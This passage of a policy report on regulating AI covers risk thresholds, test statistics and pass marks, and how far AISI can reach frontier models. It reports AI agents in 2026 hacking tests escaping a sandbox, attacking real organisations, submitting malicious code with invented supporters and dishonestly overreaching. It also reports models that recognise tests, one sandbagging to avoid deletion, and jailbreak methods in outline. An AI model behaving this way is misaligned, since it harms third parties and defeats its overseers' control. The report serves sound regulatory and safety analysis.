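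Critics have faulted both the law's breadth and the limited scope of its draft implementing decree. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, called the law's definitions broad and its regulatory triggers blunt. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reported criticism that the decree neglected risks to human rights.

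A standard based on severity needs little updating, because "risk to human life" will mean much the same in twenty years. But the Korean definition does not mention how many people a system affects, so it could miss a system that does a small harm to millions. A rule based on scale would cover that case. The AI Act uses scale as one ground for designating a model, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. Such a threshold is hard to apply before release, when a product has no users. A regulator would have to rely on the company's forecast, and the company could keep the number down by launching in stages or selling the same product under several names.

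### Open-weight models

The computing and capability rules can apply to an open-weight model on the day of its release, but they are less useful afterwards. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it by training it further on a small amount of chosen data. Fine-tuning may add a dangerous ability or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and it usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. A law would miss almost every altered version if it counted only the new training, but would cover thousands of hobbyists who had changed nothing important if it counted the total.

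It makes more sense to put the main duty on the original developer and to set a lower testing threshold for open-weight models, since their release cannot be undone. The developer would have to test what others could plausibly turn the model into. British regulators would still be unable to reach a foreign developer that sold nothing in Britain.

### Models used only inside the company

Many laws apply only when a company offers its product to others. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to a state agency.

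For models used internally, computing power is the most practical trigger because the developer knows the figure whether or not it plans to sell the model. The intended-use list helps little because it does not include writing code for the developer itself. British conditions on sales also do not reach a model used only in a company's San Francisco offices. Parliament could cover internal use in British laboratories directly. For foreign developers, it could require a record of earlier internal use and any incidents as a condition of selling the model later.

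### General-purpose models turned to a high-risk use

Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose assistant and instructs it to rank patients in its emergency department. Under the AI Act, the hospital takes on the legal duties of the system's provider because it has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that this applies to general-purpose systems.

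It is less clear when the original company is responsible. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT, not the supplier, defines its intended purpose. Under the Commission's stricter draft, a system counts as high-risk from the start if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show doctors using the product.

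The 2026 amendments require the original supplier to help a customer that becomes the provider. The supplier must provide technical documents, describe known faults and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers can therefore easily avoid the duty, leaving the hospital to test a system it did not build without that help. A British law could keep the duty whenever the supplier knew, or should have known, that customers were turning its product into a high-risk system.

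None of these rules deals well with informal use. If a hospital receptionist pastes patients' messages into a chatbot and asks which are urgent, neither the developer nor the regulator is likely to find out. The hospital has to control this through its own staff policies.

### Four systems under the four rules

The table compares four hypothetical systems. The triage tool ranks emergency patients, and the CV-sorting tool ranks job applicants. The frontier model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is sold as a general assistant. The biology model is the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, after a small company fine-tuned it on virus research.

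| System | Intended use (EU list) | Training computation (EU and California) | Measured capability | Severity of effect (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage tool | Covered: emergency triage is listed | Missed: far too small | Missed: no broad or dangerous abilities | Covered: health care, with a risk to life |
| CV-sorting tool | Covered: recruitment is listed, and ranking people is profiling | Missed: far too small | Missed: no broad or dangerous abilities | Probably covered: depends on its influence over who is hired |
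| Frontier model | Depends on how the company presents it | Covered by both thresholds | Covered | Not covered until someone uses it in a listed area, but separate frontier duties may apply |
| Small biology model | Missed: research is not listed | Missed: about a fourteenth of the EU threshold | Covered by a test for dangerous biology; probably missed by the EU's comparison with the most advanced models | Probably missed: the danger comes from misuse outside the listed areas |

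A list of uses works well for the two high-risk tools. Each British sector regulator could maintain the part covering its field, with a severity test to remove trivial cases. A computing threshold is a good first filter for frontier models, as long as ministers can revise it quickly.

The biology model is difficult because only a specific test would reveal the danger, and nothing about the model's size or stated purpose would prompt anyone to run that test. Parliament could require anyone who trains a model on defined categories of hazardous biological data to test it, however small it is. That rule would also apply to university groups working on vaccines, who would need a quick and cheap test to avoid delaying their research.

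## Setting the tests and the pass marks

The hospital triage tool and the small biology model need different tests. For the triage tool, testers have to find out how often it puts a seriously ill patient too far down the queue, whether this happens more to some groups of people than others, and what nurses do with its advice. For the biology model, they have to find out whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus and how easily a user could get round its refusals. Once someone has decided how much risk is acceptable, a regulator can set pass marks for these measurements. It also has to specify how many trials a developer must run, because a good result from a few trials may be luck.

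### Accuracy in the intended setting

For a tool that sorts cases into two groups, testers usually measure accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool finds, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly rules out. To measure either, testers need cases whose right answer they already know, such as scans that specialists have checked. A single figure for overall accuracy can mislead, because if 1 patient in 100 has a disease, a tool that never reports it is right 99 per cent of the time.

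Suppose a tool finds 190 of 200 tumours, a sensitivity of 95 per cent. A different 200 scans would probably have given a slightly different result. A common formula for the range in which the true figure is likely to lie is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured proportion and n is the number of cases. The formula gives a range of 92 to 98 per cent, but it is unreliable for proportions close to 100 per cent. Wilson's method, which is more accurate, gives 91 to 97 per cent. Statisticians call this a 95 per cent confidence interval, because about 95 per cent of ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

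If the pass mark is 95 per cent and the regulator looks only at the measured figure, this tool passes, although its true sensitivity could be 91 per cent. If the regulator requires the bottom of the range to reach 95 per cent, the tool fails, and a competing tool would have to find at least 197 of the 200 tumours to pass. The stricter rule protects patients better, but it would fail most tools with a true sensitivity of 97 per cent. The developer of such a tool could solve this by testing it on more scans, because with 2,000 tumours instead of 200, a measured 97 per cent would have a range of about 96 to 98 per cent.

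A tool's usefulness also depends on how common the condition is where people use it. Suppose the tool's specificity is also 95 per cent. In a test with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. In a screening programme where 1 person in 100 is ill, 10,000 people would include 100 who are ill, and the tool would find 95 of them. It would also raise false alarms for 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 16 per cent of its alarms would be right. Staff who see five false alarms for every true one may start to ignore them all.

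For this reason, Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that technical evaluation in the operational context should be the standard for AI, especially in fields such as policing. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, did something close to this when it tested facial recognition in an operational environment for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The tests covered using it to scan passers-by, to search for a suspect from an existing image, and to check someone an officer chooses to photograph.

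Some systems are harder to mark. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers have to ask it repeatedly to find out how reliable it is. In lending, the right answer is often unavailable because a bank never learns whether applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Differences between groups of people

The tool that found 190 of 200 tumours could still be dangerous for some patients. If 180 of the tumours were in white patients and 20 in Black patients, it might have found 176 of the 180 and 14 of the 20. Its sensitivity would then be 98 per cent for white patients and 70 per cent for Black patients, but it would still pass a test based only on the total.

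The 70 per cent figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 cases. The range is 48 to 85 per cent, so testers could not tell whether the tool was moderately worse for Black patients or missed half their tumours. To measure both groups equally well, testers need about as many cases from the smaller group as from the larger one, however small its share of the population. Testing 200 cases for every combination of two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups, for example, would take 6,000 cases.

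Combinations of characteristics, such as ethnicity and sex, matter because an average for one group can hide a large difference within it. In a test of the software that police use to search the Police National Database, the false match rate at one setting was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women.

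Those figures came from the software at a low setting. The setting determines how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match, and a lower one produces more matches, both true and false. Users may prefer more matches. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use one they knew was biased. A pass mark for adjustable software therefore has to specify the setting, and users have to keep to it.

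A test with too few errors can make a biased system look fair. The Metropolitan Police said that its live facial recognition showed no statistically significant bias at a setting of 0.6 or higher. Biometric Update reported Professor Pete Fussey's objection that this conclusion rested on seven false matches. A test with seven errors can detect only extreme bias, since with two groups of equal size, even a split of six false matches to one would not be significant by the usual standard. At settings of 0.58 and 0.56, which produced more false matches, the imbalance against Black people was significant. Before accepting that there is no difference between groups, a regulator should ask how large a difference the test could have detected.

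The regulator has to choose which difference between groups the pass mark covers, and larger samples do not settle that choice. A lending tool might, in each of two groups, reject 80 per cent of the people who would default and 10 per cent of those who would repay. If 10 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would default, the tool rejects 170 of every 1,000 applicants from the first group and 240 of every 1,000 from the second. Its error rates are the same in both groups, but it rejects more people from the second, and a larger share of the people it rejects from the first would have repaid (53 per cent, against 33 per cent). No useful tool can remove all these differences while the groups default at different rates.

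### Performance with human users

An accurate tool may not help the people who use it. In a University of Oxford trial, about 1,300 people worked through descriptions of medical problems. When the researchers gave the full descriptions to chatbots from 2024, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. Participants who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than those who used their usual methods. Chatbot users often left out important details or overlooked the chatbot's correct suggestions.

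Newer chatbots may ask better questions, but testers can only find that out with human users. The most reliable method is a randomised trial. For the triage tool, testers could randomly assign nurses to work with or without it, give both groups the same cases, and compare their final decisions. The cases should include some that the tool gets wrong. If nurses working alone recognise 40 of 50 urgent patients whom the tool rates as non-urgent, and nurses using the tool recognise only 25, the tool is making nurses miss patients they would otherwise have caught.

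The participants have to resemble real users. Volunteers who know researchers are watching may check suggestions more carefully than tired staff. Staff may also check less after a tool has been right for months, which a two-day trial can't show. Medical device regulators are used to asking for clinical evidence about products in use, but a developer of recruitment software may never have run a trial of this kind.

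### Dangerous capabilities

A high score can be a bad result for a frontier model, because programming skill is also useful for hacking. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems, using a range of methods in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The cheapest method is to ask a model hundreds of written questions about laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of experts. A low score is some reassurance, but a high score is weak evidence of practical skill.

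Practical tasks give stronger evidence. In a hacking test, the model can try to break into a computer network built for the test, and there is little doubt about whether it succeeded. Biology is harder to test because testers cannot let anyone make a dangerous virus. They have to use harmless laboratory procedures that need similar skills, then judge how well success at those procedures predicts success at the dangerous ones.

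A trial with people can measure how much a model helps beginners. Testers randomly divide beginners into two groups, let one use the model and the internet and the other only the internet, and ask both to carry out the same harmless procedure. If 20 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 without it, the model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. The 95 per cent range for that increase is about 2 to 38 points, so the effect could be trivial or very large. Several hundred participants would narrow the range, but recruiting and supervising them would take months, and developers release new models more often than that. A regulator could reserve such trials for models that do well on the cheaper tests.

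### Safeguards against misuse

Many models have a dangerous ability that the developer tries to keep users from using. The developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. Testers known as red-teamers try to defeat these safeguards, for example by disguising a harmful request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

Counting how many harmful requests a model refuses is a poor measure of its safeguards, because the result depends on how skilfully the testers wrote the requests. AISI has instead timed how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards for almost any harmful request. The UK government reported that this took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, about 40 times longer.

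A pass mark could therefore require safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack. The number would have to allow for the many more people who attack a model after its release. Ten testers working for a week put in about 400 hours, but 10,000 hobbyists who each spend an hour put in 10,000, and one of them can publish the method. Surviving the test does show that an attack takes skill and time, which may give the developer a chance to notice and stop it, as long as the developer watches for attacks and can change the filters. With an open-weight model the developer cannot do this, so the regulator should judge such a model by what it can do once someone has removed the safeguards.

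Testers should also count how often a model refuses reasonable requests. A model that refused every question about viruses would score perfectly on the harmful ones but would not help a nurse who asked a reasonable one.

### Proving that failures are rare

Some failures are so serious that even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be too high, and testers may then see no failures at all. The rule behind the earlier example of 300 safe answers allows them to calculate how much that proves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean run is the 95 per cent upper limit. It satisfies:

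(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
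| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and they can apply it separately to age and gender groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If 3,000 people take a drug and nobody has a stroke, the upper limit on the risk of stroke is 1 in 1,000. But if only 300 of them were over 80, the limit for that age group is 1 in 100.

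The rule works only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one reveals nothing about the result of another. A tester who writes 300 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times has 30,000 trials, but the model will probably treat most versions of a request alike. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials with this formula:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

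Here m is the number of versions of each request, and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.5, the 30,000 trials give about as much information as 600 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The assumption fails completely for deliberate attacks. Ordinary users run into a fault by chance, whereas an attacker looks for it and, after finding it, uses it every time. Thirty thousand refusals of ordinary requests are no evidence that the model will refuse a strange one. Once a strange request that works is public, the failure rate among people who use it may be close to 100 per cent. Testing for attacks therefore requires skilled red-teamers, however many random trials are run.

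### Road deaths and the limits of direct testing

Self-driving cars show how quickly the numbers become impractical. Americans drove so much in 2013 that nearly 33,000 road deaths amounted to only 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. The answer comes from the same rule:

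3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of showing only that it was below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. British roads have roughly 5 deaths per billion vehicle miles, about half the American rate, so a test with no deaths would need to cover about 600 million miles here.

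In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list asked why anyone would test only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in about five months and the full 8.8 billion in 14 years. This is a fair criticism of the number of years, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released its product. The cars would also have to stay the same throughout. If the company changes the driving software every month, few of the miles will apply to the version it wants to sell.

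Less serious events are easier to measure. The American rate of reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car was at least as safe in that respect. But a car could cause fewer minor injuries than a human driver and more deaths, for example if it was excellent in slow traffic but at high speed occasionally failed to see a pedestrian. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

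### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If nobody can test a claim directly, a safety case can support it by dividing it into smaller claims that people can check. The developer of a self-driving car might restrict the car to certain roads and good weather, show on a test track that it brakes for pedestrians, run rare emergencies in a simulator, and demonstrate that a second computer can stop the car if the first one fails. An assessor then checks each piece of evidence and judges whether the pieces together support the conclusion. The developer also needs evidence that simulated cars behave like real ones, because otherwise the simulator's results can't be relied on.

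Testing each safeguard separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. For example, a developer might use a model that refuses harmful requests and a separate filter that checks its answers, and want to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests succeed. If each safeguard fails less than once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail together less than once in 10,000. About 300 trials of each without a failure would be enough to support the claim, instead of 30,000 trials of the whole system. But the two failure rates can't simply be multiplied if the same trick defeats both safeguards, perhaps because neither recognises a request written in an obscure language. The assessor's most useful work may be to look for such shared weaknesses.

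The developer of a frontier model may be able to argue, based on thorough capability tests, that the model cannot do anything sufficiently dangerous. Once the model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough and that it will detect misuse and respond in time.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft also already had a safety case when one of them caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer with a launch date has at least as much reason to make that assumption, so a regulator would need its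 own experts to try to refute the developer's safety case.

### China's numerical pass marks

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets detailed numerical pass marks for chatbots and other services that generate content. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by the American research centre CSET, gives its full requirements. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the official filing and registration of services that could influence public opinion.

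The main requirement is that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output be free of 31 types of risk. These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, discriminating by gender or health, infringing copyright and invading privacy. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A service could therefore add filters that block some of the remaining 10 per cent before users see it.

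An appendix of reference methods sets out how to test this:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by technical means | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

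The developer has to update the question banks at least once a month and reassess the model after an important update. The questions that a model should answer include some about Chinese history, beliefs and ethnic groups. Without these questions, a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything politically sensitive.

The samples are large enough for pass marks of this kind. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the true rate is probably between 88 and 92 per cent. If the model refuses 285 of 300 harmful requests, the range is 92 to 97 per cent. The developer does not have to show that the bottom of either range reaches the pass mark, so a model whose true rate is slightly below the mark will often pass.

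A bigger weakness is that the 90 per cent pass mark applies to all the risks together. The bank needs only 50 questions on health discrimination, so a model could answer all of them unacceptably and lose just 2.5 per cent of the marks in a bank of 2,000. A British version could set a separate pass mark for each kind of harm, with a sample large enough to measure it. It would also need different content. The Chinese test checks whether a chatbot supports socialism, which Britain has no reason to do, and it covers what a model writes rather than how well it can hack into a computer.

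CSET notes that intense competition and the speed at which companies produce new models make it unclear how far the Chinese authorities can enforce the stricter measures. The standard still shows that a state can specify a sample size and a pass rate for a general-purpose chatbot, which British ministers and regulators have not yet done.

### What can undermine a result

A large sample does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. A common cause is that the questions have leaked into the training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published tests and their answers. If a model can really solve 60 per cent of a set of problems but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them, it will score about 70 per cent. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping questions secret and replacing them regularly. The monthly updates in China may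 help with this. However, the same Chinese standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model during training, and the result of an assessment that reused those questions would mean very little.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A system slightly below the required standard might have a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck. If its developer can run the test five times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 67 per cent. A regulator should see every attempt and require new questions for each one.

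Tests of dangerous capabilities can fail in the opposite direction if testers don't try hard enough to draw a capability out. A model that completes a hacking task in 10 per cent of attempts looks weak if testers let it try only once. Given 20 independent attempts, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a criminal can easily make 20 attempts. Better instructions, suitable software and more computing time can also raise the success rate. The regulator therefore has to specify how hard testers must try, and should assume that users will discover better methods after release.

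Unrealistic test conditions can make any system look better or worse than it is. A scan-reading tool may do well on clear images from a new machine and badly on those from an old one. A test may also contain a shortcut, absent from real work, that lets a model find the answer without doing the task. The AI Security Institute has caught models cheating in its evaluations, and it treats the number of cases it detected as a minimum. Testers therefore need to read the records of what a model did, as well as its score.

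The remaining threat is that a language model may recognise a test. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Recognising a test does harm only if it changes the model's behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

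Developers have published more about how often models recognise tests than about how this recognition changes their behaviour. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for offering little or no estimate of how such awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Testers could check for this effect by comparing a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour on tasks copied closely from real use. If it behaves better in the obvious tests, a regulator should give those results little weight.

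## Getting access to a model and testing it safely

A tester may need to switch off a frontier model's filters, read all the text it generates while working out an answer, and try it before it goes on sale. A customer who buys access can do none of these things. Only the developer can give a tester this access, and in Britain the developer decides how much to give AISI and when.

### What AISI receives and what it reports

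The AI Security Institute (AISI) often works on a snapshot, a copy of a model saved before the developer has finished it. AISI researchers used snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 to study whether a model would sabotage AI safety research if its developer used it as a research assistant.

Anthropic has sometimes given testers more access. It said in September 2025 that government researchers had received non-public versions of its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The testers also worked with early safeguards and data from classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful requests. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

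No British law sets a minimum testing period, so the time available depends on the developer's launch date. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said in July 2026 they were getting far less time with models before release. A short period favours automated tests, which can run overnight, over laboratory trials with beginners.

AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can then fix faults before launch. It also briefs other parts of government. Narayan said in published evidence to a UK parliamentary committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom. In a 2024 description of its approach, AISI said it would publish selected results but leave out commercially sensitive and national security information. It also said it would keep the details of its methods secret so that nobody could prepare a model for the tests.

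### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a piece of data hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. In an attack simulation, it must attack a whole network, from first reconnaissance to full control.

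The model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures (2026), a blog summarising the figures, reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. The average number of steps is the more useful comparison, because ten attempts give only a rough success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 60 per cent.

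According to The Decoder, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI planned further tests in which defenders would watch the network and respond. The April result therefore did not show whether the model could take over the network of a well-run bank.

### Levels of access

What a tester can conclude depends on what the developer provides:

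| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the product as sold | How it treats ordinary users, and how hard its safeguards are to defeat | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Answers with the safeguards off | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | Whether it held back, and why it acted as it did |
| Internal workings: its written reasoning, its parameters and the calculations inside it | Whether it recognised the test, and whether this affected its choices | Whether the tester has interpreted the evidence correctly |
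| Training records and staff | Whether test questions were in the training data, and what the developer's own tests found | Anything the developer did not record or will not disclose |

Suppose a tester sets a model 100 hacking tasks. With its safeguards on, the model completes 5 and refuses 95. With them off, it completes 80. From the first result alone, the tester could not tell whether the model was bad at hacking or good at it but blocked by strong safeguards. The difference matters because safeguards can be bypassed. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government summary from December 2025, reports that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system AISI had tested.

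Access to a model's internal workings helps most when the model may be behaving well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's investigators examined records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour using tools that interpret a model's internal calculations. According to cheema, in 43 per cent of the records the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. A tester who saw only the model's answers could not have measured this. But another AI model scored the records, and the percentage does not show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous.

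Testers can use training records to establish facts that more testing cannot, such as whether the questions in a biology test were in the model's training data. Engineers can also tell testers about experiments that went badly and never appeared in a published report.

Each further level exposes more of the developer's secrets. A regime could start with the first two levels for every frontier model and require the others when a model does well on a dangerous task or its results don't make sense.

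### The incidents of July 2026

Testers who turn off a model's safeguards remove a protection just as they are encouraging the model to do something dangerous. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their permitted tasks during hacking tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating these incidents as one kind of failure, because their causes and remedies differ.

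An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model left its isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described several agents communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. She asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), what rules there were for reporting such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

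AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They did this through internet access that AISI had deliberately given them for downloading tools, not by breaking out. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support it. A volunteer maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

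Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor predictions of what either model would do elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked.

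AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. But agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty.

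### Keeping a test contained

AISI has since improved its security and monitoring. Its testers must now justify giving a model internet access. AISI also said it was introducing tighter network controls, monitoring that could block an action as it happened, and checks that each task had a permitted solution. AISI (2026) said in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

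A later experiment supports that principle. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to recognise where the test ends, and shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

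Newer models may be easier to contain. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. At 3.1 per cent, a tester doing 122 runs would still expect about four violations.

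Testers also have to protect the model from theft, because a thief who copied its parameters could run it without safeguards. The simplest protection is to leave the model on the developer's computers and test it over a secure connection. However, the developer could then record the questions and train its next model on them. Secret tests therefore need either an enforceable ban on the developer keeping the questions or a secure computer that neither side controls alone.

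AISI told GitHub, the website where the agent had submitted its code, about the incident and planned an independent review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models. It did both voluntarily. If Parliament forced developers to hand over models with the safeguards off, it could reasonably require the tester to meet a security standard, accept inspections and report its own incidents.

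### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

AISI's position with American developers had looked strong earlier in the year. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords AISI had been among the few organisations able to examine two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release.

The US government was meanwhile taking more control. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CNBC's sources said the White House had also begun deciding which organisations could use the most restricted models, although officials called the arrangement voluntary (The Next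 Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports statements from the company and the government. Anthropic said publicly that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Jones adds that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

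Anthropic's explanation is incomplete. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 was also limited to American organisations, yet AISI tested it. The July incident may have contributed, since Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests afterwards, but the company did not give that as its reason.

A second case followed within weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior US official said "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The request was only for American agencies to test first, but if their review lasts until launch day, AISI cannot test before release. *Anthropic skirts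 UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) had already reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier models.

AISI did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. In that test, the model nearly always considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI had regained access within about two months, but nothing prevents Anthropic from withholding the next model.

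### What a law on access would have to specify

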